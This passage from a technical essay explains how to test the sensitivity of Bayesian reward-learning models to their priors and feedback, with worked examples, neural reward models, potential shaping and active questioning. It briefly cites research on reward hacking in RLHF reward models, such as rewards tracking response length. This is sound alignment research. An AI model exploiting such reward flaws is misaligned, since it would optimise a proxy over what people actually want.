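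But the same pattern can come from a careless owner. Someone who slightly dislikes speed, with a β of 0.4, would pick the slower option 60 per cent of the time. If they made 12 slower choices out of 20, as we would expect, the posterior and both slopes would be identical to the first owner's.

### Checking the model's predictions

Simulated feedback can detect a poor fit that power-scaling misses. The designer draws reward functions from the posterior, uses the model to simulate people's answers, and compares them with the real ones. With β fixed at 3, the robot infers that the first owner dislikes speed, so the simulated owners pick the slower option about 19 times out of 20. The real owner picked it 12 times out of 20. Under the model, the chance of 12 or fewer such choices is about two in a million.

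Inferring β weakens this check, because the model can fit the disagreement as noise and simulate answers that look much like the real ones. The total can also match by accident. In the length example, the model predicts that the better answer will win about 69 times out of 100, and it won 70 times. The designer can see the fault only by looking separately at the pairs where the longer answer is worse, which requires somebody to suspect length.

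Testing predictions on held-out answers, which the designer set aside before fitting, has the same weakness if those answers come from the same mix of pairs. The test is more useful for comparing models. If the designer added noise as a feature, the robot could predict about 95 per cent of the first owner's new answers. For the careless owner, no extra feature could raise accuracy above 60 per cent on questions like these. A failure to improve is less informative than an improvement, because the designer may not have tried the right feature.

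The designer can tell these two owners apart by asking the same questions again, even without knowing what is missing. The careless owner would repeat an answer 52 per cent of the time, and the owner who cares about noise would repeat it 91 per cent of the time. If the designer repeats 20 questions, the owner who cares about noise has a 97 per cent chance of giving the same answer to at least 16 of them, while the careless owner has about a 1 per cent chance. The mistakes have to be independent, so the designer should leave enough time for people to forget their first answers. Swapping the order of the options would also reveal someone who always picks the one on the left.

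Repetition would work for answer length too. The quality model predicts that two independent judgements of the same pair will agree about 58 per cent of the time, but these raters would agree about 84 per cent of the time. The higher agreement would show that the raters are responding consistently to something outside the model, but not that it is length.

A designer who knows where the feedback is biased can concentrate further questions there. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in a subset of situations. In that subset, the labels lean slightly towards the better action in one world and the worse action in the other. Labels from outside the subset don't help a learner tell which world is real. If something identifies the affected situations, the learner can find out by asking about those. The number of questions needed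 depends on how common the situations are and how strongly the labels lean.

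## Can the test be run on neural reward models?

Power-scaling needs draws from a posterior, plus the log prior and log likelihood of each draw. Most reward models for language models can't supply these. Such a model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, and training finds a single setting of the network's parameters that makes people's comparisons probable. There is no posterior to draw from, and usually nobody has written down a prior. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that these models give no principled measure of uncertainty. They suggest two practical replacements, which are an ensemble of several reward models and a Bayesian treatment of the network's last layer. Other researchers have put priors on hidden factors or on the rewards themselves. (The derivations and worked numbers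 below are original.)

### Weight decay as a prior

Ordinary training often does include a prior under another name. Weight decay adds a penalty for large parameters to the average loss over n comparisons:

average loss + (κ/2) × (sum of squared parameters)

Multiplying by −n turns this into a log likelihood plus the log of a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/(nκ), apart from a constant. Training with weight decay therefore finds the most probable parameters under that prior, and doubling κ is the same as raising the prior to the power 2. (Some popular optimisers apply the decay separately from the loss, which makes the match approximate.)

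Because the variance depends on n, an engineer who collects ten times as many comparisons and keeps the same κ also makes the prior ten times as precise. The extra data therefore doesn't reduce the prior's share.

Refitting the model with more and less weight decay is a crude substitute for power-scaling. Because it compares single estimates, it can't separate a stronger prior from a weaker likelihood. Training runs also vary with the random seed, so the engineer would need several runs at each setting to see the effect of decay.

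Decay towards zero also leaves out what is probably the most influential assumption, the network that training starts from. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of measuring uncertainty in reward models and found that model size and initialisation mattered most. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. Such a model contains the preferences of earlier annotators, who may have answered different questions for a different purpose.

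The ensembles in *RewardUQ* penalise each member's distance from its own starting parameters instead of from zero. If those parameters came from an earlier reward model, strengthening the penalty would show how far the new model's preferences depend on the earlier annotators. The test would then be about values, which it would not be with most priors on network weights.

### A posterior for the last layer

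Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made Bayesian inference practical by restricting it to the network's last layer. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to summarise each frame of an Atari game in 64 numbers. The training tasks include predicting the player's action, predicting the next frame and ranking the demonstrations. The method then freezes every layer except the last, so the reward is a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model. With 66 comparisons, a laptop drew 100,000 posterior samples in about five minutes.

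Policies trained on the resulting rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32, while the policy based on the mean reward averaged 390.7. The posterior also helped to expose a bad policy in Beam Rider, which did nothing, survived until the emulator timed out and scored 0. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players, but its return at the 5th percentile of the posterior was −1,557.1, compared with 31.5 for that player.

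The method has draws and a likelihood for each draw, so scaling the likelihood is straightforward. Scaling the prior is less useful. Brown and colleagues let the prior take any form and set the length of the weight vector to 1 when comparing policies. A uniform prior over vectors of that length is constant, so power-scaling can't test it. An informative prior would be hard to specify, because someone would need an opinion about individual features that the network learned itself.

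Likelihood scaling has problems here too. The demonstration rankings also helped to train the features, and scaling the last layer's likelihood does not change that earlier influence. The likelihood also treats the 66 pairs among 12 demonstrations as independent answers, although a complete ranking of 12 items contains at most 29 bits of information.

New feedback can also add information that repeated feedback can't. In Breakout, the predicted return of a policy that never released the ball was at first 41.2. Brown and colleagues added one demonstration from this policy, ranked worst, and one from a strong policy, ranked best. The idle policy's predicted return fell to −5.0, while the 5th percentile of the strong policy's predicted return rose from −370.2 to 289.1. Doubling α would only have repeated the original comparisons, which involved neither policy.

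Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, applied the Laplace approximation to a small language model. This method treats the posterior as a normal distribution centered on the most probable parameters, with the curvature of the loss there as its precision. They used it only for the final head, which has about 512 parameters, although training adjusted about 6 million.

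Their system used the uncertainty to choose which responses to compare, and another reward model stood in for the human. After 1,400 comparisons, its best setting predicted 59.7 per cent of held-out preferences, against 56.1 per cent for standard training. In a single run of 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent. The uncertainty evidently helped the system choose comparisons, but these results don't show whether the posterior had the right width.

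The prior must have mattered a lot early in training. With a linear head, each comparison adds curvature to the log-likelihood in one direction. Cercola and colleagues updated the model every 200 comparisons, so after the first 200, at least 312 of the 512 directions had no curvature from the feedback. The regulariser alone determines the posterior in those directions. If the regulariser is ordinary weight decay, scaling it changes how strong the learned preferences can be but can't favour one kind of response over another.

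### A prior on hidden factors

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reward easier to interpret. Their model describes each response by how strongly it activates 1,024 hidden factors, and a shared set of weights turns these activations into a reward. The activations and weights cannot be negative, and all have gamma(1, 1) priors, which favour small values and so encourage the model to rely on few factors.

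The prior seems to have helped. On one benchmark, RewardBench, the model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000. On a set of pairs where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

A language model described the most heavily weighted factors in readable terms, such as safety refusals. This comes closest to a prior on recognisable values, but the descriptions were written after training and every factor had the same prior. Factor 343 represented safety refusals in the main run, but factors 205, 823 and 917 did so in another, so nobody could have had a belief about factor 343 in advance.

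This prior is a gamma(1, 1) distribution, which is an exponential distribution with rate 1, so raising it to the power α changes the rate to α. Doing this for both activations and weights has the same effect as dividing the rationality coefficient β by α², apart from the units of reward. The test would therefore measure sensitivity to how consistent people are, not to assumptions about which factors they care about.

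Duan and colleagues already vary something close to the likelihood's exponent. They use variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts it to resemble the posterior. Their objective is

average log likelihood under the approximation − η × (divergence of the approximation from the prior)

Without the restriction to a simple family, the best distribution would be proportional to prior × likelihood^(1/η). They set η to 0.00001, which would count every comparison 100,000 times if the log likelihood were summed over comparisons. Their published algorithm averages it instead, so the exponent for the shared weights is 1/(nη), where n is the number of comparisons. With the same η, the exponent is 2.5 for 40,000 comparisons and 0.25 for 400,000. Anyone power-scaling this model should first work out what exponent the training has already applied, since α = 1 may not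 correspond to the fitted distribution.

Changing η tenfold had little effect on accuracy. At η = 0.000001, the weakest setting overall, the model scored 72.7 per cent on RewardBench, against 64.5 per cent for the ordinary reward model. This is the nearest published experiment to power-scaling a neural reward posterior, but accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so it can stay the same while the inferred strength of every preference changes.

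### Priors on the rewards themselves

Two methods avoid priors on weights or factors. *MAVRL* gives the reward of each action in each state a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and decisions to stop the robot. This prior means that, before any feedback, every action is as likely to be good as bad, and few rewards are above 2 or below -2. Strengthening the prior brings the machine closer to indifference where it has little feedback.

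However, reweighting the draws can fail here. The likelihoods for comparisons and ratings use the sampled rewards, but those for demonstrations and stops use a separate network's estimates of each action's long-run value. All the reward draws share these estimates, so they all have the same demonstration likelihood. The importance weights are therefore equal, and the measured sensitivity to demonstrations is zero.

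Experiments with deliberately corrupted feedback suggest that the true sensitivity is large. On two grid maps, the combined method kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when the researchers corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops. Corrupting the demonstration reduced it to 38 per cent on one map and 50 per cent on the other, even though there was only one demonstration and there were 64 comparisons. The weighting may partly explain this. As written, the objective averages the log likelihood within each type of feedback before adding the types together, which raises each comparison's likelihood to the power 1/64 relative to the demonstration's. Refitting with different weights would be a better check than reweighting, and it is practical because fitting a grid map takes about five seconds.

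The method that Bajgar and colleagues published in 2026 suits power-scaling better. It approximates a joint posterior over the long-run values of actions, so each draw has its own demonstration likelihood. One step of arithmetic then recovers the rewards:

reward of an action = its long-run value − discount × expected value of the best next action

The designer can evaluate the prior at those rewards, which provides the last of the three ingredients. The training loss gives equal weight to the log likelihood and the divergence from the prior, so the designer doesn't have to correct for a hidden exponent. The normal prior on rewards is as easy to interpret as the one in *MAVRL*. But in large environments, training compares the posterior with the prior only at sampled states, so sensitivities at other states may not mean much.

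Bajgar and colleagues designed their method partly in response to AVRIL, the earlier approximation that *MAVRL* builds on. AVRIL is overconfident because it ties the reward posterior to a single estimate of long-run values, and hence to a single policy, which ignores uncertainty about the best policy. If the tie is too strong, the posterior collapses towards a point. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, policies based on AVRIL's average rewards scored −22.2, compared with 70.8 for the newer method and 75.4 for slow, accurate sampling. When each method chose its own demonstrations, AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 of 30 requests, perhaps because its uncertainty barely changed with new data.

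### What a bad approximation does to the test

Suppose an approximate posterior is normal and has the right mean, but its standard deviation is c times the correct one. Reweighting its draws then shifts the mean, measured in the approximation's own standard deviations, by c times the correct amount. It also narrows the distribution by c² times the correct amount.

AVRIL's 90 per cent intervals had only 52 per cent coverage, so c would be about 0.43 if width were the only error. When we double the likelihood's exponent, a posterior that should narrow by 35 per cent would seem to narrow by 6 per cent, and its likelihood sensitivity would fall from about 0.09 to 0.02. A well-informed posterior would then look as though the feedback hardly affected it. Prior sensitivity falls in the same way, so an overconfident approximation can also hide a dependence on the prior.

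Checking for this error takes little computation. Scaling the prior and the likelihood together raises the whole posterior to the power α. If the posterior is normal, its standard deviation must shrink at a rate of 35 per cent per doubling of α near α = 1, regardless of how much of the precision comes from the prior and how much from the feedback. A much smaller measured rate means the approximation is too narrow.

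An approximation that reverts to the prior causes a different error. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the feedback is equivalent to one measurement of 2 with standard deviation 0.5. The correct slope of the mean when scaling the likelihood is 0.22. If the draws mistakenly come from the prior, reweighting them gives a slope of 5.5, while refitting with the same faulty method gives 0. Such a large disagreement between reweighting and refitting is a good reason to distrust the approximation.

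The Laplace approximation is inaccurate when the posterior is skewed. For the person who chose A in all ten questions, with a prior standard deviation of 2, doubling the prior's exponent shifts the mean by 0.65 posterior standard deviations. The Laplace approximation gives 0.49 because it leaves out the long tail of very strong preferences, which the prior limits.

Ensembles have a similar problem with width. Suppose each member starts at a random draw from a normal prior, is penalised for moving away from that start, and is fitted to the same data. It ends at s × start + (1 − s) × data, where s is the prior share. The members' standard deviation is then √s times the posterior's, so with a prior share of 0.1 the ensemble has about a third of the correct spread. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of that spread. Hahami and colleagues calculate a relative error of about 71 per cent in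 the variance for five members, so reweighting so few would be close to pointless.

### Checking predicted preferences

Even with perfect draws, the log prior of a set of network weights can be a poor guide to values. In many networks, an engineer can double all the weights in one layer and halve those in the next without changing any reward, but a normal prior on the weights gives the original and rescaled networks different probabilities. Sensitivities for individual weights would mostly describe how the network is parameterized.

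Predicted preferences are easier to interpret. Each posterior draw gives a probability that a person prefers response A to response B, and the covariance formula for slopes applies to that probability as it does to a weight. It also applies to the probability that A has the higher reward.

Suppose a reward head has two features, each with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People chose the response with more of the first feature in 70 of 100 comparisons. The second feature never varied.

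| How A differs from B | Probability that A has the higher reward | Change per doubling, prior scaled | Change per doubling, likelihood scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more of the first feature | over 99.9% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| One unit more of both features | 79% | +7 points | +1 point |

The first prediction is secure. Confidence in the second depends mostly on the prior. Tightening the prior around zero amounts to assuming that the unfamiliar feature doesn't matter, so it raises the model's confidence about a response that differs in a way nobody has judged. An engineer who raises weight decay to be cautious could therefore make the model more confident about unusual responses.

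A prior on weights isn't a belief about people, even when we measure its effect on predictions. But the engineer could still conclude from a high prior sensitivity that the comparisons barely determine this preference and that the result depends heavily on an arbitrary modelling choice.

### A policy with the form of a posterior

There is a second Bayesian formula in language-model training, and it is easy to confuse with a posterior over rewards. After fitting a reward model, engineers often train the language model to earn high rewards while penalising its divergence from a reference model. The best policy π for a given prompt is

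π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) × exp(r(response) / λ)

where π_ref is the reference model, r is the learned reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley explained this as Bayesian updating in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The reference model serves as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Up to a constant, the training objective equals −λ times the divergence between the policy and the distribution above, so it is highest when the two are the same. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that this explains where the penalty comes from, since the same term appears whenever variational inference approximates a posterior.

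We can power-scale this formula. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B 0.1, B's reward is 2 higher than A's, and λ = 1. The trained policy then outputs B 45 per cent of the time. Squaring the reference probabilities lowers this to 8 per cent, and squaring the likelihood, which is the same as halving λ, raises it to 86 per cent. The outputs therefore depend on both the reference model and the reward.

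The "posterior" here is a distribution over responses, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward. Its evidence is the imagined event that the response is optimal, which no person reported. The human feedback entered earlier, when r was trained. All three percentages would be the same whether B's lead of 2 came from a million comparisons or from the reward model's initialisation.

Hahami and colleagues add reward uncertainty to the policy formula by averaging exp(r/λ) over a distribution of possible rewards. If that distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the effective reward becomes μ + σ²/(2λ), which favours responses the reward model is unsure about. They also derive a pessimistic version, μ − σ²/(2λ), by letting an adversary choose the reward distribution subject to a penalty. If A's reward is known and B's lead has a standard deviation of 3, the policy picks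 B 99 per cent of the time under the first rule and 1 per cent under the second. Averaging an ensemble's rewards, taking the lowest one and subtracting a multiple of the variance are all limits or special cases of the pessimistic rule. Each depends on a well-calibrated reward distribution, which the policy formula can't provide.

*Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) examines when an update of this kind is literally a posterior. The responses and the evidence must share one joint probability distribution, which Ortega treats as an extra assumption that the penalty alone doesn't justify. Even when the assumption holds, the update determines rewards only up to a constant for each context. Adding 10 to the rewards of both A and B leaves the policy unchanged, so we can't tell from the policy whether the reward model gave both responses high or low rewards.

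## What should be checked, and what should follow from a warning?

Power-scaling can check any quantity that each posterior draw determines, so somebody has to choose the quantities. The obvious choice is the reward weights, since they are what the inference produces. But different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, and then a warning about a weight may not matter. (The worked examples below are original calculations.)

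### Different rewards, same behaviour

Attach a number ψ(s) to each state s that a robot can be in, and change the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + ψ(s) − γ × ψ(s′)

γ is the discount, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this kind of change, called potential shaping, in 1999. At each step the robot gains ψ for the state it is in and loses the discounted ψ of the state it enters. Each loss cancels the next gain, so over a whole run only the ψ of the starting state remains. Every plan from that state therefore gets the same bonus, and the ranking of plans doesn't change.

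For example, suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, with γ = 0.9. Let ψ be 0 for the hall and 10 for the kitchen.

| Move | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | −9 |
| Stay in the kitchen | +1 |
| Kitchen to hall | +10 |

If the robot starts in the hall, the added rewards total 0 whether it enters the kitchen and leaves again (−9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0) or enters and stays for good. The owner's demonstrations would be equally likely with or without the added rewards, yet someone reading these numbers would probably conclude that the owner hates the robot entering the kitchen.

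Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the extent of this ambiguity for tasks of fixed length. With a fixed environment and distribution of starting states, two rewards make a noisily optimal expert behave identically only if they differ by potential shaping, ignoring states the expert cannot reach. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the directions in which the weights θ can move without changing behaviour are the same for every value of θ. A designer who knows the environment can therefore work out these directions before collecting any feedback.

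In the two-room example, suppose the designer gives each of the four rewards an independent normal prior with standard deviation 1. Even after unlimited demonstrations with a known β, the posterior standard deviation remains 0.87 for the rewards for changing rooms and 0.50 for the rewards for staying put. Power-scaling would indicate a weak likelihood for all four, however many demonstrations the owner gave. Comparisons between short clips that end in different rooms could resolve the ambiguity if people judge a clip by its total reward, because the ψ of the last state doesn't cancel.

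The warning is harmless if the robot will work in the same environment, but it can matter a good deal elsewhere. Suppose the software attaches the reward of +10 to the action of leaving the kitchen, and one day the door is stuck. The robot collects 10 each time it pushes at the door and only 1 for standing still, so it keeps pushing. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result doesn't cover this case, because the environment has changed.

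### Measuring the decision instead

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the intended use of the learned reward. They define a "feasible set" of all reward functions consistent with the feedback, then ask how large a loss the ambiguity among these functions could cause in that use.

In Lazzati and Metelli's illustration, Alice values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible set still allows any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. An estimate at the midpoint, 0.2, can be off by at most 0.82, while one based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be off by about 1.64. Lazzati and Metelli call 0.82 the "uninformativeness" of the feedback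 for this use.

The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which way Alice would rather steer. A Bayesian learner that treated the same feedback as firm constraints would still produce a probability that she prefers the right, but that probability would depend entirely on how the prior is distributed over the feasible set. Power-scaling the likelihood would not reveal this dependence, because each reward function has a likelihood of either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a power leaves it unchanged. If the prior were uniform, scaling it would have no effect either, so the range is a useful check in a case where power-scaling can't detect the problem.

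With an ordinary noisy-choice likelihood, the designer can use the posterior draws to measure how much a decision depends on the prior. The designer calculates one plan's lead over the other for each draw, and the covariance formula then gives the slope of the average lead. Expected regret is also useful. It is the reward a plan loses compared with the best plan under each draw, averaged over the draws.

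Suppose a robot can follow a careful plan, worth θ, or a faster plan, worth 0.5. The prior on θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares two owners who gave different feedback.

| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on θ: mean, standard deviation | 4, 1 | 0.525, 0.2 |
| Posterior mean, standard deviation | 2.00, 0.71 | 0.505, 0.20 |
| Shift in θ per doubling of the prior's exponent | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.07 standard deviations |
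| Diagnosis for θ | Possible conflict | Data dominate |
| Average lead of the careful plan | 1.50 | 0.005 |
| Prior exponent at which the plans tie | 7 | 1.25 |
| Expected regret of the careful plan | 0.004 | 0.076 |

Power-scaling gives a warning for the first owner, but the robot wouldn't change its plan until the prior was seven times as precise. It gives no warning for the second owner, although making the prior only 25 per cent more precise would tie the plans, and any further increase would reverse the robot's choice.

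A reversal isn't necessarily serious. For the second owner, the two plans are almost equally good on average, so the robot's expected regret is about 0.08 with either. Changing the prior hardly affects that figure, but learning more about θ would reduce it. Expected regret is also the most that a perfect answer could be worth to the robot, so the robot can use it to help decide whether another question is worth the owner's time. For the first owner, another question almost certainly isn't worth asking, despite the warning.

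### Parameters that stay sensitive

Kallioinen and colleagues ran into the same problem with a model unrelated to rewards. They fitted two Gaussian processes to 133 measurements of head acceleration during a simulated motorcycle crash, one for the average acceleration and one for the spread around it. A Gaussian process is a flexible curve whose parameters control how wiggly it is and how far it swings. Statisticians already knew that data provide little information about each of these parameters separately, because a change in one can make up for a change in another.

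All four parameters had high prior sensitivity, which was hard to interpret, so the researchers looked at the model's predictions. Around 20 milliseconds into the recording, the predictions were sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, and the prediction interval widened as the researchers strengthened the prior. They doubled the standard deviation of the prior on σ_f, the parameter that controls the size of the swings in the average.

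| Parameter | Prior sensitivity, original prior | Prior sensitivity, wider prior |
|---|---|---|
| Length-scale of the average | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Length-scale of the spread | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Size of swings in the average | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Size of swings in the spread | 0.14 | 0.26 |

After the change, the predictions were no longer sensitive to the prior, and they fitted the raw data well. Yet every parameter's sensitivity was still well above the 0.05 threshold, and one had become more sensitive. Anyone who insisted on clearing every parameter warning would have kept adjusting a model whose predictions were fine.

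For a reward learner, the quantities to check are usually the difference in reward between two plans and the expected regret of the plan it selects. The individual weights are still worth checking if the reward will be used in a new environment, or if someone will read the weights as a description of what a person values.

### Asking a better question

If a decision depends on the prior because the feedback is weak, the natural response is to collect feedback that bears on that decision. More of the same feedback may not help. Mindermann and colleagues describe Alice, who designs a reward function for a program that buys her airline tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid a night flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right ticket, a $7 non-stop flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise night flights. Inverse reward design would infer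 from her reward function only that the non-stop flight was the best available.

Their method, active inverse reward design, instead asks Alice to choose from a short list of reward functions. In the example, both reward functions on the list ignore stopovers, so one would buy a $6 night flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more to her than $2. The method chooses each list to maximise the expected information about the true reward:

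expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known

The second term matters because some answers are unpredictable only because the person has no clear preference, and such answers reveal little.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers, on a ticket-buying task with 100 flights and on a grid map with 20 objects. In one comparison, as few as five questions with randomly chosen short lists led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design. Choosing the lists actively helped further. When the true reward was non-linear but the method assumed a linear one, the posterior became narrow while behaviour in new environments stayed poor, so a narrow posterior is not a good reason to stop asking questions. No list of reward functions can help with a feature, such as lava, that the training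 map lacks, so somebody has to supply a map that contains it.

Merker and colleagues deal with features that the person did see but neglected. Their robot identifies those features from the variation in the person's demonstrations. Its prior over them is flat, so when it chooses questions for their expected information, it automatically asks about them. The largest improvement over the standard method was 30.8 per cent, after four questions, in a kitchen task with two neglected features. A competing version also aimed its questions at the neglected features but kept the misleading inferences from the demonstrations, and it learned more slowly. But if the robot wrongly decides that the person neglected a feature, it throws away good evidence.

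In the user study, the prior significantly improved the learned reward, as did the explanations of which features to focus on, and the improvement was larger when the robot used both. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find them itself. Answering questions was far less physically demanding than guiding a robot arm by hand, with average ratings of 3.8 and 31.7 in two separate groups of 12. The difference in overall workload was not significant.

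### Questions about behaviour

A robot that tries to learn every weight will spend questions on differences that don't affect what it does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid this by having the designer define what it means for two reward functions to agree. They might agree if they predict the same answers or rank behaviours in the same way. Another option is a published measure called the EPIC distance, which treats rewards that differ only by potential shaping as the same. If f(θ, θ′) measures the agreement between two reward functions, the method picks the question with the highest value of

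Σ over answers q of: E[P(q | θ) × P(q | θ′) × f(θ, θ′)] / E[P(q | θ″)]

where θ, θ′ and θ″ are independent draws from the current posterior. This is the agreement that the method expects between two draws after it hears the answer. Like power-scaling, the method reweights existing draws instead of refitting the model.

Ellis and colleagues tested whether what the method learned in one setting transferred to another. In one test, a simulated robot learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking questions about one model of robot arm, then had to apply what it learned to a different model. In another, the questions were about comments on a veterinary forum, and the learned reward had to judge writing on a philosophy forum. The new criteria beat the usual one, which seeks information about the weights, by up to 85 per cent. The answers came from simulated people who followed the assumed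 choice model, so the tests show how well the method picks questions but not how well it works with answers from real people.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to demonstrations. In each state, the robot's intended action may be the best one, nearly the best, or worse than some alternative by at least a set amount. The method selects the starting state from which a demonstration should reveal most about these classifications. It aims for a policy whose regret is below a limit ε with probability at least 1 − δ, which also gives the designer a rule for when to stop requesting demonstrations.

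They prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations, but it is very loose. With 100 states, four actions, a discount of 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is more than a trillion. In experiments on a ten-by-ten grid with two possible starting states, a version that gave more weight to frequently visited states met the target within 50 requests. A criterion that sought information about the rewards did noticeably worse there. On a smaller grid where the robot could start anywhere, the two kinds of criterion did about equally well. Aiming at behaviour seems to help most when much of the environment is irrelevant to the task.

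Their experiments also showed a flaw in an earlier method, which requested demonstrations wherever its predictions of the expert's actions were least certain. One map contained a "jail" that the robot could never leave. Every action in the jail was equally good, so the simulated expert acted at random, and the earlier method kept requesting demonstrations there without gaining useful information.

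### When asking is impossible

When nobody is available to answer, or the robot has to act before it gets an answer, it can plan cautiously. The inverse reward design robot did this by judging each plan on the sampled reward functions that scored it lowest, and so it avoided lava.

A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids things that people would have liked. Suppose a robot can take a detour with a reward of −3 or a shortcut across one square of unknown terrain, whose reward has a uniform prior from −9 to 9. The worst-case planner takes the detour because the shortcut's reward could be as low as −9. But the shortcut has a two-thirds chance of being better, and the detour gives up an average of 3 units of reward per trip.

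Lazzati and Metelli propose a different cautious rule, minimising the largest possible regret. If the robot takes the shortcut and the terrain turns out to be worth −9, it loses 6 compared with the detour. If it takes the detour and the terrain would have been worth 9, it loses 12 compared with the shortcut. Under their rule, the robot therefore takes the shortcut. The rule counts missed benefits as well as harm, which is reasonable for a delivery robot but perhaps not for one that could injure somebody.

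Both rules depend on the limits of the prior. If the limits were −2 and 2, the worst-case planner would take the shortcut too. Power-scaling never changes these limits, so it can't test the assumption that determines the plan. A normal prior has no limits, so the plan depends on the number of draws instead. With a standard deviation of 3, the worst of 10 draws averages about −4.6 and the worst of 1,000 averages about −9.7. If the detour carried a penalty of 6, a robot would usually take the shortcut if its software used 10 draws and the detour if it used 1,000. The designer should therefore choose the level of caution explicitly, for example by planning for the 5th percentile.

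### When the prior and the answers disagree

A conflict warning is harder to act on because power-scaling doesn't indicate whether the prior is wrong, the answers were careless, or the model of how the person answers is wrong. Scaling each prior and each group of answers separately can help narrow down the cause, and so can asking the same questions again. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest that a modeller who finds such a conflict may want to use a less informative prior or distributions with heavier tails.

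The choice of tails matters more than it may seem. Suppose a designer gives the weight on breaking irreplaceable things a normal prior with mean −5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the owner's answers imply a weight of 0 with the same standard deviation.

| Prior | Model of the answers | Most probable weight |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | −2.50 |
| Heavy-tailed | Normal | −0.25 |
| Normal | Heavy-tailed | −4.75 |

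The heavy-tailed distribution is a Student's t with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5. When both distributions are normal, the result is a compromise that neither the designer nor the owner supports. When one has heavier tails, the result favors the other side, because the heavier-tailed distribution gives more probability to values far from its center. A designer who chooses the tails is therefore deciding in advance which side will prevail in a serious disagreement, and should probably do so knowingly.

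There is a good case for letting the designer's prior override the feedback in this example. Kallioinen and colleagues changed the prior in their body-fat model because it was informative by accident. They point out that if the prior had been based on real knowledge, changing it after seeing the sensitivity might have been inappropriate, since it would have been an inherent part of the model. A prior against irreversible harm can be deliberate in this way. People rarely give feedback about disasters, so the answers that bear on them may be few and badly considered. Too little caution is also the worse error, because an owner can correct a robot that is too careful but can't restore what a careless one has destroyed.

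The case for letting people's answers override the prior is that the system exists to find out what people want. A designer's view of other people's values can be mistaken, out of date, or wrong for a particular person. For example, the owner of a demolition firm has good reasons to want things broken. If no amount of feedback can outweigh the prior, the robot follows the designer's wishes and only appears to learn the owner's.

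A prior is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Suppose the designer is 99.9 per cent sure that the owner objects to breaking irreplaceable things. Suppose also that β is 1 and that, in each question, the option that breaks something is worth 2 less than the alternative if the owner objects and 2 more if not. Each answer in favour of breakage then multiplies the odds against the designer's belief by 7.4. Four such answers, which could all come from one misread instruction, reduce the probability that the owner objects to 25 per cent.

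For harms that must not happen, it may be better to keep the safeguard out of the prior. Lazzati and Metelli's list of uses for a learned reward includes planning under a limit on a separate cost. With such a limit, the robot can learn the owner's values from an ordinary prior that answers can override, while the planner rejects any plan that would cause too much irreversible damage. The limit is still the designer's value judgement, but it is explicit, and four careless answers can't remove it. This doesn't work for values that nobody can express as a limit, and for those the designer still has to choose how strong to make the prior.

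### Tuning the prior until the warning stops

Kallioinen and colleagues warn twice against repeatedly adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. They designed the check to find accidental choices and unexpected sensitivities, and stress that prior sensitivity isn't a fault in itself.

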